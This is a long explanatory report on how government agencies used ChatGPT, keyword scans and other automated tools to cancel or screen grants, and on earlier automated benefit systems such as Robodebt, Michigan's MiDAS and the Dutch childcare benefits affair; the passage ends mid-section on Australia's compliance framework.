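A "No" from ChatGPT rarely kept a grant from being cancelled. Fox and Cavanaugh reviewed the 400 or so grants that nobody had flagged and, according to the American Historical Association and its fellow plaintiffs, presumed them wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. McDonald and Wolfson could suggest exceptions, mainly for projects on the American Revolution or cancellations that would look bad, but not for any grant marked as DEI. The list of grants to keep was mostly archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington,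 Thomas Jefferson, the Adams family and Albert Einstein.

A "Yes" therefore meant certain termination, while a "No" left a grant with about a one in ten chance of surviving. If ChatGPT had flagged nothing and the same one in ten had survived, about 70 more grants would have been kept, a small share of 1,477. DOGE had decided to end nearly everything awarded under President Biden, and the chatbot mainly supplied written reasons.

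### "Only an intermediary step"

The government describes a smaller role for ChatGPT than the plaintiffs do. Fox testified that he read every grant description himself and used the model to pull out key phrases, so that McDonald and Wolfson could see why he thought a grant might relate to DEI without calling him about each one. He said he had edited every rationale. He called the model "only an intermediary step" and "not the decision-making factor". The government's lawyers similarly argued that ChatGPT's answers merely brought out context.

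When asked how he had filled in the rationale column, Fox first mentioned "extractors" that can be layered onto Excel, then "closed-source aggregators". He mentioned a language model from OpenAI only after further questions. When the lawyer asked why he needed a model if he had read everything, Fox said he could have filled in the column on his own and didn't know why he had used the model.

The plaintiffs say that the rationales in the merged list match ChatGPT's output word for word. The list published by the American Historical Association also contains errors that someone revising the rationales by hand would probably have fixed. In the rationale for a project on Navajo and Lakota, the accented letter in "Diné", the Navajo people's name for themselves, appears as two stray symbols, a common fault when text passes between programs. The name is correct in the description in the next column.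 The same fault appears in the name of an Indigenous language of Mexico.

McMahon points out that neither Fox nor the government could name a grant for which Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and let the grant continue. If he did read all 1,162 descriptions, he evidently saw no reason to object to ChatGPT's rationale about the intern in Roswell.

The added context was supposed to help McDonald, but he did not know that it came from a chatbot. In his deposition he said several of the rationales made no sense. One concerned a plan to digitize old anatomical books with paper flaps that lift to show the organs underneath. ChatGPT had flagged it for "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald agreed that this mischaracterized the grant. He had told Fox by email on 1 April that NEH considered the N/A projects "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", but DOGE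 rejected his recommendation to spare them.

### The notices

The list of organizational grants that DOGE meant to cancel is dated 1 April 2025. As published in the American Historical Association's *NEH Grants* (2026), it has columns for the title, description, recipient, remaining money and decision, but none for a reason. An early entry, marked "TERM" in the decision column, is a University of Michigan excavation at Jebel Barkal in Sudan, a city of the ancient kingdom of Kush. None of the grant's $149,782 had been paid out.

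Fox sent most of the notices on 2 April, just under a month after he joined the government. He sent them from an email account outside the agency's normal system, with McDonald's name at the bottom. The next day he reported that 1,208 of the 1,220 notices to organizations had gone through.

The notices all used much the same text. One version told recipients that their grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities", that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It also said that an executive order of 19 February 2025 required NEH to drop everything the law did not oblige it to do. McDonald acknowledged in his deposition that the order does not mention NEH.

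That version did not mention DEI or give any reason specific to the recipient's project, so the Boston Symphony Orchestra could not have learned from it that a chatbot had flagged its project for sharing cultural heritage. Some writers felt the loss immediately. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. In her lawsuit she says NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. Her notice came on 3 April, four weeks before the leave was due to begin.

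## From one-time lists to continuous screening of grants

The humanities review was a single three-week pass through grants that the endowment had already made. Several agencies have since adopted tools that check grants repeatedly, such as when someone applies, when the next year's funding is due, or when a recipient pays a bill.

### Lists at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research in most fields outside medicine. People were searching its grants for keywords before DOGE existed. The website *US keywords*, which collects the word lists used on federal grants and websites, traces one list to an October 2024 Senate commerce committee report on NSF-funded projects. The report grouped its keywords under headings such as gender, race and environmental justice. Some entries on the website are cut off mid-word, such as "enhancing divers", which would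 match both "enhancing diversity" and "enhancing diverse".

NSF, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies later disclosed their search terms in a lawsuit brought by University of California researchers. According to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* (2026), the agencies relied heavily on keyword searches to end those researchers' grants. The agencies also confirmed cutting projects that "expressed, or were presumed to express", viewpoints the administration disfavored. A keyword search can only support a presumption about viewpoint, because the words in an abstract show the project's topic rather than the researcher's opinions.

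Records released in October 2026 show a less technical method. Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, obtained NSF messages from April and May 2025 by or about Zachary Terrell, one of several DOGE affiliates who arrived at the foundation that spring. Alder (2026) reports in *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* that the messages suggest Terrell used a list of grants from the Florida governor's office and recommended ending grants from programs that Congress had required NSF to run. On 19 May, Terrell wrote that the White House "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated", and added that he thought NSF had not yet terminated the grants he was passing on. The list is redacted in the released copy.

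People chose the grants in these exchanges. The messages Alder describes show officials sending one another lists of grants to end. Someone may have used a keyword search to compile the lists, since "misinformation" is an easy word to search for, but the messages do not show software selecting grants.

The records created a problem for Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who had told a House committee in July 2026 that "the White House is not involved in which proposals get funding" at NSF. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat on the committee, accused him of trying to mislead Congress. The White House replied that Kratsios had been speaking for its Office of Science and Technology Policy, which he leads. That is hard to reconcile with his statement, which referred to the White House as a whole. He might have defended himself better by distinguishing between funding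 new proposals and ending existing grants, although few listeners would have understood his answer so narrowly.

The White House also said DOGE had given agencies guidance on "retrospective, one-time grants" in line with Trump's order against DEI. That explanation does not obviously cover a list about misinformation.

NSF has since also moved toward routine use of software. Its program officers were told in a December 2025 memo to "maximize their use" of automated review tools, according to an article carried by colleges4us (2025).

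### The August 2025 order and the new clause

Trump made the review of grants a standing duty with Executive Order 14332, signed on 7 August 2025. It applies to discretionary grants, for which an agency chooses the recipients. Each agency head had to put a senior political appointee in charge of reviewing new funding announcements and awards, and agencies must now check existing awards against their priorities every year. The appointees must use their own judgment and may not routinely defer to the recommendations of others, including expert reviewers.

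The order also required agencies, as far as the law allows, to add terms to their grants that permit termination for convenience, as contracts do. Agencies could then end a grant that no longer advanced their priorities or the national interest. Recipients would also have to give a written justification each time they drew grant money.

NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, put its version of the termination clause into awards issued from 1 October 2025. Ginexi's *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant* describes the clause as NIH's way of carrying out the August order. By accepting the money, a recipient agrees that NIH may end the award if it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The clause applies to new grants, renewals and each year's continuation of older grants, as the University of Iowa told its researchers. It applies only "to the extent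 authorized by law", so it cannot override a statute that sets narrower grounds for termination. It also does not bind recipients who are protected from it by a court order.

Research projects normally take several years, but an agency head can rewrite a statement of priorities in an afternoon. Under the new clause, that rewrite can make a project eligible for termination even if the project hasn't changed. NIH replaced its February 2025 statement of priorities with a longer one in August.

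A federal judge in Rhode Island struck down a set of new grant conditions from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) because the government had not adequately explained why it needed them, according to Law360's *HUD Grant Conditions Void For Failing APA, Judge Rules*.

The clause governs when an agency may end a grant, and the standing tools determine which grants come to the agency's attention. Some screen projects before the agency commits money, and others monitor how recipients spend it. Only two of the tools have a documented connection to grant terminations.

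| Tool | Screens before award | Monitors spending | Feeds terminations |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH: text scan of grants | Yes | No | Yes |
| Two health department agencies: AI review for DEI and similar concepts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health department: "Defend the Spend" payment checks | No | Yes | None known |
| Health department: AI analysis of audit reports | No | Yes | Possibly, through enforcement |
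| HUD: AI check of invoices and contracts | No | Yes | None known |
| Transportation Department: AI tracing of foreign links | Yes | No | None known |

### How NIH scans its grants

NIH set out its procedure in *Reviewing Grants for Priority Alignment*, staff guidance dated 12 December 2025. It covers applications about to receive money and every ongoing project, except grants under litigation or court orders. NIH pays most multi-year grants in yearly installments and requires a check before each one, so a five-year grant would go through the process at least five times.

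NIH staff first run a "computational text analysis tool" over the grant. The National Institute of General Medical Sciences, an NIH institute, maintains the tool, and no outside vendor is known. It looks for terms that NIH has associated with grants outside its priorities, and can also factor in whether NIH has withdrawn the funding notice the researcher applied under. This sounds like a keyword search, but whether the tool uses AI is unconfirmed. NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include 'Health Equity,' 'Structural Racism'* reports that a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, did not answer when asked about this, and said only that the tool "was developed to uphold gold-standard scientific rigor".

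If the tool finds nothing, the award can proceed. If it flags the grant, staff must compare the project with the director's priorities, record which parts do not fit, and negotiate changes with the recipient's institution. According to the guidance, staff are "not just 'changing words'", since most projects will also need changes to the work. For example, a project framed around "health equity" might shift to reducing one particular health disparity. The changes become binding terms of the award, and NIH can terminate the grant if the recipient breaks them.

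After an institute releases a grant, NIH's central grants system scans it again. A review team marks a flagged grant yellow if it needs more negotiation and red if the team thinks negotiation is unlikely to work. Either color puts the grant on hold.

Termination is the last resort, and NIH has made it much more laborious than the humanities terminations were. An institute must explain why it cannot renegotiate, describe any aspects of the project that favor keeping it, and consider commitments the recipient has already made because it expected the money, such as hiring staff or admitting students. The NIH director must approve each case. Staff must also check that the grant contains the new clause and, if it doesn't, wait for the next yearly installment, which will include it. A grant already in its last year must run to its end, but without the usual automatic extension.

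These protections are real, but the guidance also lets NIH stop funding a grant without going through them. Staff may not issue the next installment until they have dealt with every area of "non-alignment", so a disputed grant can run out of money during the negotiation. It is unclear how this rule fits with the instruction to wait for the next installment before terminating an older grant.

Opinions of the guidance differed. The article carried by colleges4us included the view that it was "a positive step" because it would let researchers discuss terminations and push back. One NIH employee told NOTUS anonymously that a colleague had spent hours working through a single grant with its lead researcher.

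### A word list that the staff cannot see

The scan searches for about 235 terms, including "gender", "minority" and "vaccination refusal", and flags as many as half of grants, according to New York Times findings relayed by the Association of American Universities (AAU). The flagged grants included projects on cancer, diabetes and heart disease. Flagging half of grants does little to narrow the work, and for each flag a scientist must document either a revision or a reason for leaving the project unchanged. The Times listed this as one cause of a slowdown in NIH awards. AAU also pointed to other causes, including a long government shutdown.

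Government Executive (2026) reported in May that NIH employees have to certify whether a grant is on the spreadsheet of flagged projects, but have not received the list of words. Some of them pooled their experience to guess which words are on it. *Fact Check, Part 3*, by 27unihted, reports that staff at four institutes compiled every term that had led to renegotiation between the fall of 2025 and early 2026. It also describes the set of terms as continuously changing. If so, the same grant text could pass one year and fail the next.

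Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has repeatedly denied that there is a list of banned words. He may be right in a narrow sense, because a reviewer can clear a flagged project. The guidance says that studies of a racial group are acceptable if they are scientifically justified, and that research involving federally recognized tribes is within the agency's priorities, but it also says that terms "such as LatinX" should not be used. When an NIH program officer told Bhattacharya at a public meeting that staff had orders to remove words from applications, he replied, "That's against my orders."

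Jeremy Berg, an adviser to the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, looked for the effects in public data by comparing the titles of 777 grants that NIH funded in fiscal year 2024 and renewed in 2025. Grant titles normally stay the same from year to year, but Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026* reports that specific words had disappeared from some of them. This is good evidence that researchers were rewriting their grants under pressure. It is weaker evidence about the scanning tool, because fiscal year 2025 ended more than two months before NIH issued the December guidance and because, as Berg notes, DOGE associates or staff working under orders apparently did some of the early flagging.

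Renegotiation makes the effects of screening hard to count. NIH normally funds 98 or 99 percent of these yearly renewals. If it still funds nearly all of them after making researchers change the titles and some of the work, a count of terminations would leave out most of the tool's effects.

### Palantir and payment checks at the health department

HHS has a separate AI tool for grants outside medical research. Its Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which funds programs such as Head Start and foster care, reported two tools in the department's 2025 list of AI uses. One identifies grants that conflict with Trump's orders against DEI, and the other does the same for job descriptions. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* reports that both entries list Palantir, a data analysis company, as a vendor. The stated purpose of both tools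 is to speed up review and reduce work for staff.

GAO's *Grants Management*, released in December 2026, confirms that ACF and the Administration for Community Living, which funds services for older and disabled people, used an AI tool in this way. ACF's was probably the Palantir tool. The tool checked both existing awards and new applications for "concepts found in the executive orders", which suggests that it did more than match exact words. HHS leaders made the final decisions to change or terminate awards, and political appointees now have final approval of new ones.

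After awarding a grant, HHS uses a system called Defend the Spend to review requests for payment before releasing the money. It began doing so in April 2025 in response to an executive order. For a time, the name also referred to an email inbox, staffed by DOGE, where officials across the department had to ask permission before they could advertise a grant. CBS News reported that HHS dropped that requirement after notices had stalled.

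GAO measured how much the payment checks delayed payments. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median request that went through the system took two days at ACF and three at the Administration for Community Living, compared with one day for requests that did not. That delay is small for most recipients, but 7,052 ACF payments took more than a week in 2025, up from 578 the year before. Those were only 3 percent of ACF's payments, though a week without money can matter a great deal to a small charity with wages to pay.

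HHS added a third kind of check in May 2026, when it announced that it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to analyze audit reports from all 50 states. Gustav Chiarello, the assistant secretary in charge, complained to Newsday that under the old system "everyone files an audit and it lands with a thud". The program looks for recipients that file late or repeatedly fail to fix problems their auditors have found, according to Feldesman's *HHS To Use Artificial Intelligence Tools To Track Grantee Compliance*. This may be the standing tool with the clearest criterion, because an auditor has already identified the problem and the recipient has either corrected it or not. A flag could lead to enforcement, and some recipients might eventually lose their grants.

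### An invoice for every check

HUD plans to track spending in much finer detail. The department pays out roughly $77 billion a year in grants to cities, housing authorities, charities and others. Irving Dennis, its acting chief financial officer, told senators in July 2026 that HUD did not know how recipients spent the money. He planned to use AI to collect information on "every check that's cut from the grantee to the vendor", along with the invoice or contract behind it.

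Bracken (2026), in *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns*, reports that HUD tested the tool on 10 grantees and that Dennis called the pilot a "great success". HUD does not appear to have published the results. A test on ten willing grantees could show whether the software can collect and read invoices, but it is too small to show how well the software handles the bookkeeping of thousands of organizations. Dennis aimed to start on 30 September 2026, but there seems to be no public confirmation that HUD met that date. HUD's public inventory of AI uses did not list the tool the week before.

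HUD would monitor money it had already awarded. Dennis presented the tool as a way to find waste, fraud and abuse, and said recipients could send their data daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly so that reporting would not burden them. He has said more about how HUD will get the documents than about what will happen if one is missing or does not match, although a missing invoice could mean either theft or that a shelter's only bookkeeper was away.

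The housing and technology experts Bracken interviewed thought the tool could save effort, but they worried that it would make grant payments less certain and that small recipients could not afford to contest its errors. A week before the planned start, none of the dozens of housing organizations and think tanks Bracken contacted had heard of the tool. Sharon Cornelissen of the Consumer Federation of America saw it as part of a broader pattern of AI "rolling out quickly without due diligence".

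The experts also worried about political use. HUD can use a collection of invoices to find double billing, but an official could also search it for payments to immigrant groups, using a word list much like Fox's. There is no evidence that HUD plans to do this. But Dennis said that after the pilot his colleagues' "minds started energizing as to what we can do with this data", so HUD may use the data for more than its original purpose.

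Someone will also have to follow up on the flags. *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services* (Bracken, 2026) describes GAO findings that HUD's staff shrank by 29 percent in 2025 and that the department cut its technology contracts heavily. People who dealt with the department blamed slow technology services partly on "fewer HUD staff with technical knowledge".

### Checking researchers' foreign links

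The Transportation Department screens research grant applicants before it awards any money. It is deepening its background checks on these people and organizations and using AI to trace their links to foreign adversaries, Graham (2026) reported in October in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants*. In 2025 the department had instead made a one-time cut, when DOGE and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy terminated tens of millions of dollars in university research grants, including projects on some of Duffy's own interests, according to *Inside DOGE’s hunt for ‘woke’ transportation research funding* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2025).

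The new screening has a firmer legal basis than a search for "woke" research, because federal agencies that fund research must have policies to keep out improper foreign influence. But software may treat something ordinary, such as a former colleague in Shanghai or a common Chinese surname, as suspicious. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) urged agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination in this work. Applicants rejected at this stage may never learn why, since agencies turn down many applicants for ordinary reasons.

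The Defense Department wants to keep screening research grants after it awards them. In a January 2026 directive, it told its AI office to find "automated vetting and continuous monitoring capabilities" and to create a common database of research grants, C4ISRNET (2026) reported. Asked whether the department would hire more people for this work, an official pointed to the directive. The department also ordered a year-long "damage assessment" of selected past research, including cases that a House committee on China had flagged partly with its own AI tools.

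## Automated systems that stop payments to individuals

Governments were using software to cut off individual benefits long before DOGE started sorting grants. Several of those systems failed badly enough to prompt official inquiries, so there are better figures on their errors than on those of any system DOGE ran.

Most of these systems applied fixed rules or statistical models fitted to past cases to everybody on the rolls, and were not AI in the current sense. The worst mistakes came from agencies relying on records that did not measure what matters under the law, and often stopping payments before anyone had checked. These mistakes had little to do with how sophisticated the software was. If an agency switched to a language model and changed nothing else, it would probably repeat both.

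### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia pays working-age benefits every two weeks. Recipients report what they earned in each two-week period, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. Employers separately report to the tax office what each person earned over a year or part of a year.

From 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, that compared those two records to recover overpayments. It went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's summary of the later public inquiry. When the tax record showed more income than a person had reported, the department asked for an explanation. If the person did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the software spread the income evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit, and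 the difference became a debt.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, truthfully reporting zero income each time. The tax record correctly shows A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose the full payment is $600 a fortnight, the first $150 of earnings doesn't count, and each dollar above that reduces the payment by 60 cents. Earnings of $1,000 would reduce the payment by 0.6 × $850, or $510, leaving $90. Since the person received $600, the software shows an overpayment of $510 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $6,630 in total, although the person was not overpaid at all.

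Both databases were correct. The debt came entirely from averaging the income, which is accurate only for people who earn about the same amount all year. Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Under these rules, someone who earned $300 in one fortnight and nothing in the next should have their payment reduced by $90, but the average of $150 a fortnight would not reduce it.

Few people on benefits have steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the tax and academic years do not coincide. Some recipients never answered the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent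 reform*. The department was supposed to exclude or help vulnerable people, but the markers identifying them in their files often lapsed.

*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for the inquiry, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

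The fault was publicly known for most of the time the scheme ran. Newspapers and welfare groups were criticizing it by the end of 2016, and members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly rejected averaged debts. Each ruling settled only one person's case, so the department kept raising these debts. It stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. Some people with these debts had presumably been overpaid, but the averaged figures cannot show how many.

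Catherine Holmes, who led the commission, had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she wrote that she was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which the scheme failed the public.

### Child benefit and the missing return flight

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), started with a much better match. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally must live in the United Kingdom. A parent can claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family moves abroad.

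The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find those families. In a 2024 pilot, it sent the Home Office, which runs the border, the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office checked these details against airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

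Airlines send these records before departure, so they show who planned to travel. A parent who cancels a trip, or who flies out and comes home by ferry, therefore appears to have left. HMRC knew this, so experienced staff looked each person up in the payroll tax system and excluded anyone who still had a job in Britain. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for proof of residence.

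HMRC found 61 percent of them ineligible, compared with about 50 percent in its other child benefit checks, and estimated that it had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments. The pilot is good evidence that a data match can catch real overpayments at a useful rate, but it also temporarily cut off 1,411 eligible families. HMRC also ended payments to people who never replied, so the 61 percent may include some eligible parents who missed a letter.

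HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, with three changes. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process because the experienced staff were not available and the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The Home Office searched five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and did not notice until after the rollout had begun. Claimants who had traveled to most European countries now got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 people.

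| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, HMRC checked the people in the payroll row before stopping any payments, so none of them lost one, but in the rollout it stopped their payments first and checked afterward. If HMRC had kept the original order, it would have opened about 18,470 enquiries and found 49 percent of those people ineligible. It actually found 38 percent ineligible, so dropping the initial check explains a little under half of the fall from the pilot's 61 percent. The longer search period may account for some of the rest. HMRC cites its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which made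 it easier to pass.

The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* reports that one mother lost her payments over a flight she never checked in for because she was in the hospital with sepsis. Some people in Northern Ireland had flown out of the UK and come home through Ireland, across a land border that the data did not cover. HMRC also opened enquiries about children who were born after the parent had supposedly emigrated.

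HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend a payment. Having staff decide probably protected few people once the only early step that needed real judgment was gone.

In mid-October, calls from claimants increased and members of Parliament began to complain, and HMRC realized that something was wrong. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. By mid-November, it had run the payroll check and restored 5,327 payments. HMRC estimates the savings from the rollout at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected for the year. Compensation has totaled £3,200, shared among 51 people.

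The scheme restarted in March 2026, with 50 new cases a week. HMRC brought back the early payroll check, added ferry and rail journeys to the data, and gave people a month to respond before suspending payments. The time to respond is probably the most valuable change, because most eligible families who are wrongly matched can now keep their payments by completing some paperwork.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

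Michigan's unemployment agency went further than HMRC and let software decide who had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015 it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. In the *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called the program "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, or fixed chains of if-then rules.

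MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what people had claimed. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by mail. Claimants who did not reply were found to have intentionally misled the agency. Some of the multiple-choice answers also triggered a fraud finding, even when the person denied any intent to mislead. The program could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

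The findings usually came out at night, and automatic notices then ended any current benefits and demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the program began seizing tax refunds and then wages.

Many people did not see the questionnaire in time. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013, and the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014. By then she was deleting the agency's emails unread. A year later the agency claimed $7,095 from her, plus a penalty of $28,380.

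A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review the program's recommended decisions. It had also suggested wording to keep people from thinking the questionnaire was voluntary. The agency followed neither recommendation, but it did take CSG's advice to spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a period if nobody supplied better information.

Two years before Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system made the same mistake, averaging wages that employers reported quarterly and comparing them with claimants' weekly reports. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals in one large group of cases to averaging. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. The system also had trouble importing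 data and often accused people without all the relevant information, according to records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

The 93 percent in that title, the best-known figure about MiDAS, comes from an early review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44 percent of the 22,589 in which staff had been involved, or about 70 percent overall. Staff often applied the same logic trees as the program, which may be why so many of their findings were also reversed.

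People whose fraud findings were reversed sometimes still owed money. The agency says most of them had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, admitted reporting the wrong wages and said it was a mistake. The agency sought $9,355 in repayment and $22,702 in penalties from her. MiDAS was therefore better at finding overpayments than the reversals suggest, but very bad at identifying fraud.

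The agency turned off the automatic findings in August 2015. It later agreed in a lawsuit to review the old cases, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The model used in the Dutch childcare benefits affair is the closest here to modern AI, because it learned from past applications. The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance toward childcare in advance, based on their own estimates, and settles the difference later. From 2013, its model scored applications by how likely they were to contain an error, and officials examined those with the highest scores.

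One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. A low income could also raise the score. Officials who received a high-scoring case did not learn what had produced the score, so they had a reason to suspect the parent but no particular problem to look for.

Parents then had to document their childcare costs, sometimes after the payments had already stopped. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, or if a form lacked a signature, the administration could demand the whole year's allowance back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The administration also refused payment plans to many parents whom it suspected of acting deliberately.

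The national ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament uncovered much of the rest. A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected but has since recognized many more.

Some of this was the result of decisions by human investigators rather than the model. The 232 families had all used the same childcare agency, and a team of investigators had treated the agency's customers as suspects as a group. Where the model was involved, it selected parents for examination, and the recovery rule then left them with ruinous debts over a missing document. With a milder rule, the same biased scores would still have been unfair but would have done far less damage.

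### Care hours by formula

An allocation formula sets how much support a person gets and does not check for errors or fraud. A new formula can therefore cut someone's care when nothing about the person has changed.

Arkansas adopted an automated system in January 2016 to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment, but state officials thought this was arbitrary and wanted a more objective method. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal regulators had approved the wider program on the understanding that the state would start using an objective tool.

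Under the new system, an assessor asked a long list of questions, about 60 of which counted. The software worked like a flowchart, putting each person into a category with a set number of hours of help. A one-point difference on a single answer could reduce a person's help by dozens of hours a month. One assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client's foot had been amputated. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had her help cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

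The formula came from interRAI, an international network of researchers, and compared levels of need with one another. The state chose how many hours of care to assign to each level, so the total was a budget decision.

The people who sued said their hours of care had fallen by an average of 43 percent, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's opinion in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A lawyer for the recipients writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the program's 8,000 participants faced cuts. Officials said many others gained hours.

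Some of the cuts were mistakes that came out only in court. Brant Fries, who helped design the formula, agreed during his testimony to work through one plaintiff's assessment by hand. The state's lawyers then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes problems, which affected about 19 percent of recipients, and had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. Ordinary appeals had not exposed either error. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, nine won, mostly on procedural grounds.

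In May 2018 a judge barred the state from using the formula because its public notice had not properly explained the change, not because of the coding errors. The state moved to another system and later agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over further cuts and terminations, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

Idaho had similar problems with a formula it built itself. Some people's care budgets fell by as much as 42 percent around 2011. Court proceedings showed that the state had discarded most of its data as unreliable and built the formula on the rest.

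Nebraska now has a similar dispute. In July 2025 it began using interRAI assessments to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. The Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services' *Implementation and Use of Assessment Tools for Developmental Disability Waiver Participants Report* (2026) shows that, of 4,570 people, 53 percent stayed in the same funding tier under the new assessment, 24 percent moved to a higher tier and 17 percent moved to a lower one. The department concludes that these outcomes are not materially different from those of its old tool. That conclusion is generous, because only about 10 percent of reassessments between 2018 and 2024 led to a lower tier.

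The department has a reasonable explanation for part of the increase. It used to reassess people mainly when their care teams requested it, and there was little reason to request it for someone who needed less help than before. Some of the new cuts may therefore be corrections that were years overdue. The figures do not show whether the new tiers are right.

Bamer (2026) reports in *Mental health professionals highlight errors in Nebraska assessment for developmentally disabled* that two parents who work in mental health told a state advisory committee that officials had made typing errors when copying the table that turns an assessment into a funding level. The parents estimated that the errors could give one person nearly $68,000 too much and another the same amount too little. The department said it would review their concerns. A supervisor already checks every assessment that lowers someone's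 funding, but a supervisor who relies on the same table would not notice an error in it.

The parents also objected that the system lowers funding for people who live with their families. Tony Green, the official in charge, refused to pause the cuts while an outside review, due to report in the spring of 2027, is under way, because the state would have to keep paying for the increases in the meantime. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* describes one person who lost funding, Doug, who had one-on-one care at his day program for 20 years. The National Health Law Program's *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services* summarizes another man's lawsuit challenging the formula.

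### Cancellations under an old rule

Software can also stop payments unlawfully when nobody updates it after the law changes. Australia introduced its Targeted Compliance Framework in 2018 to make people on unemployment benefits apply for jobs, attend interviews and meet other requirements. At first officials had to reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who persistently failed to comply. In April 2022 Parliament changed the law to require officials to consider the person's circumstances before deciding.

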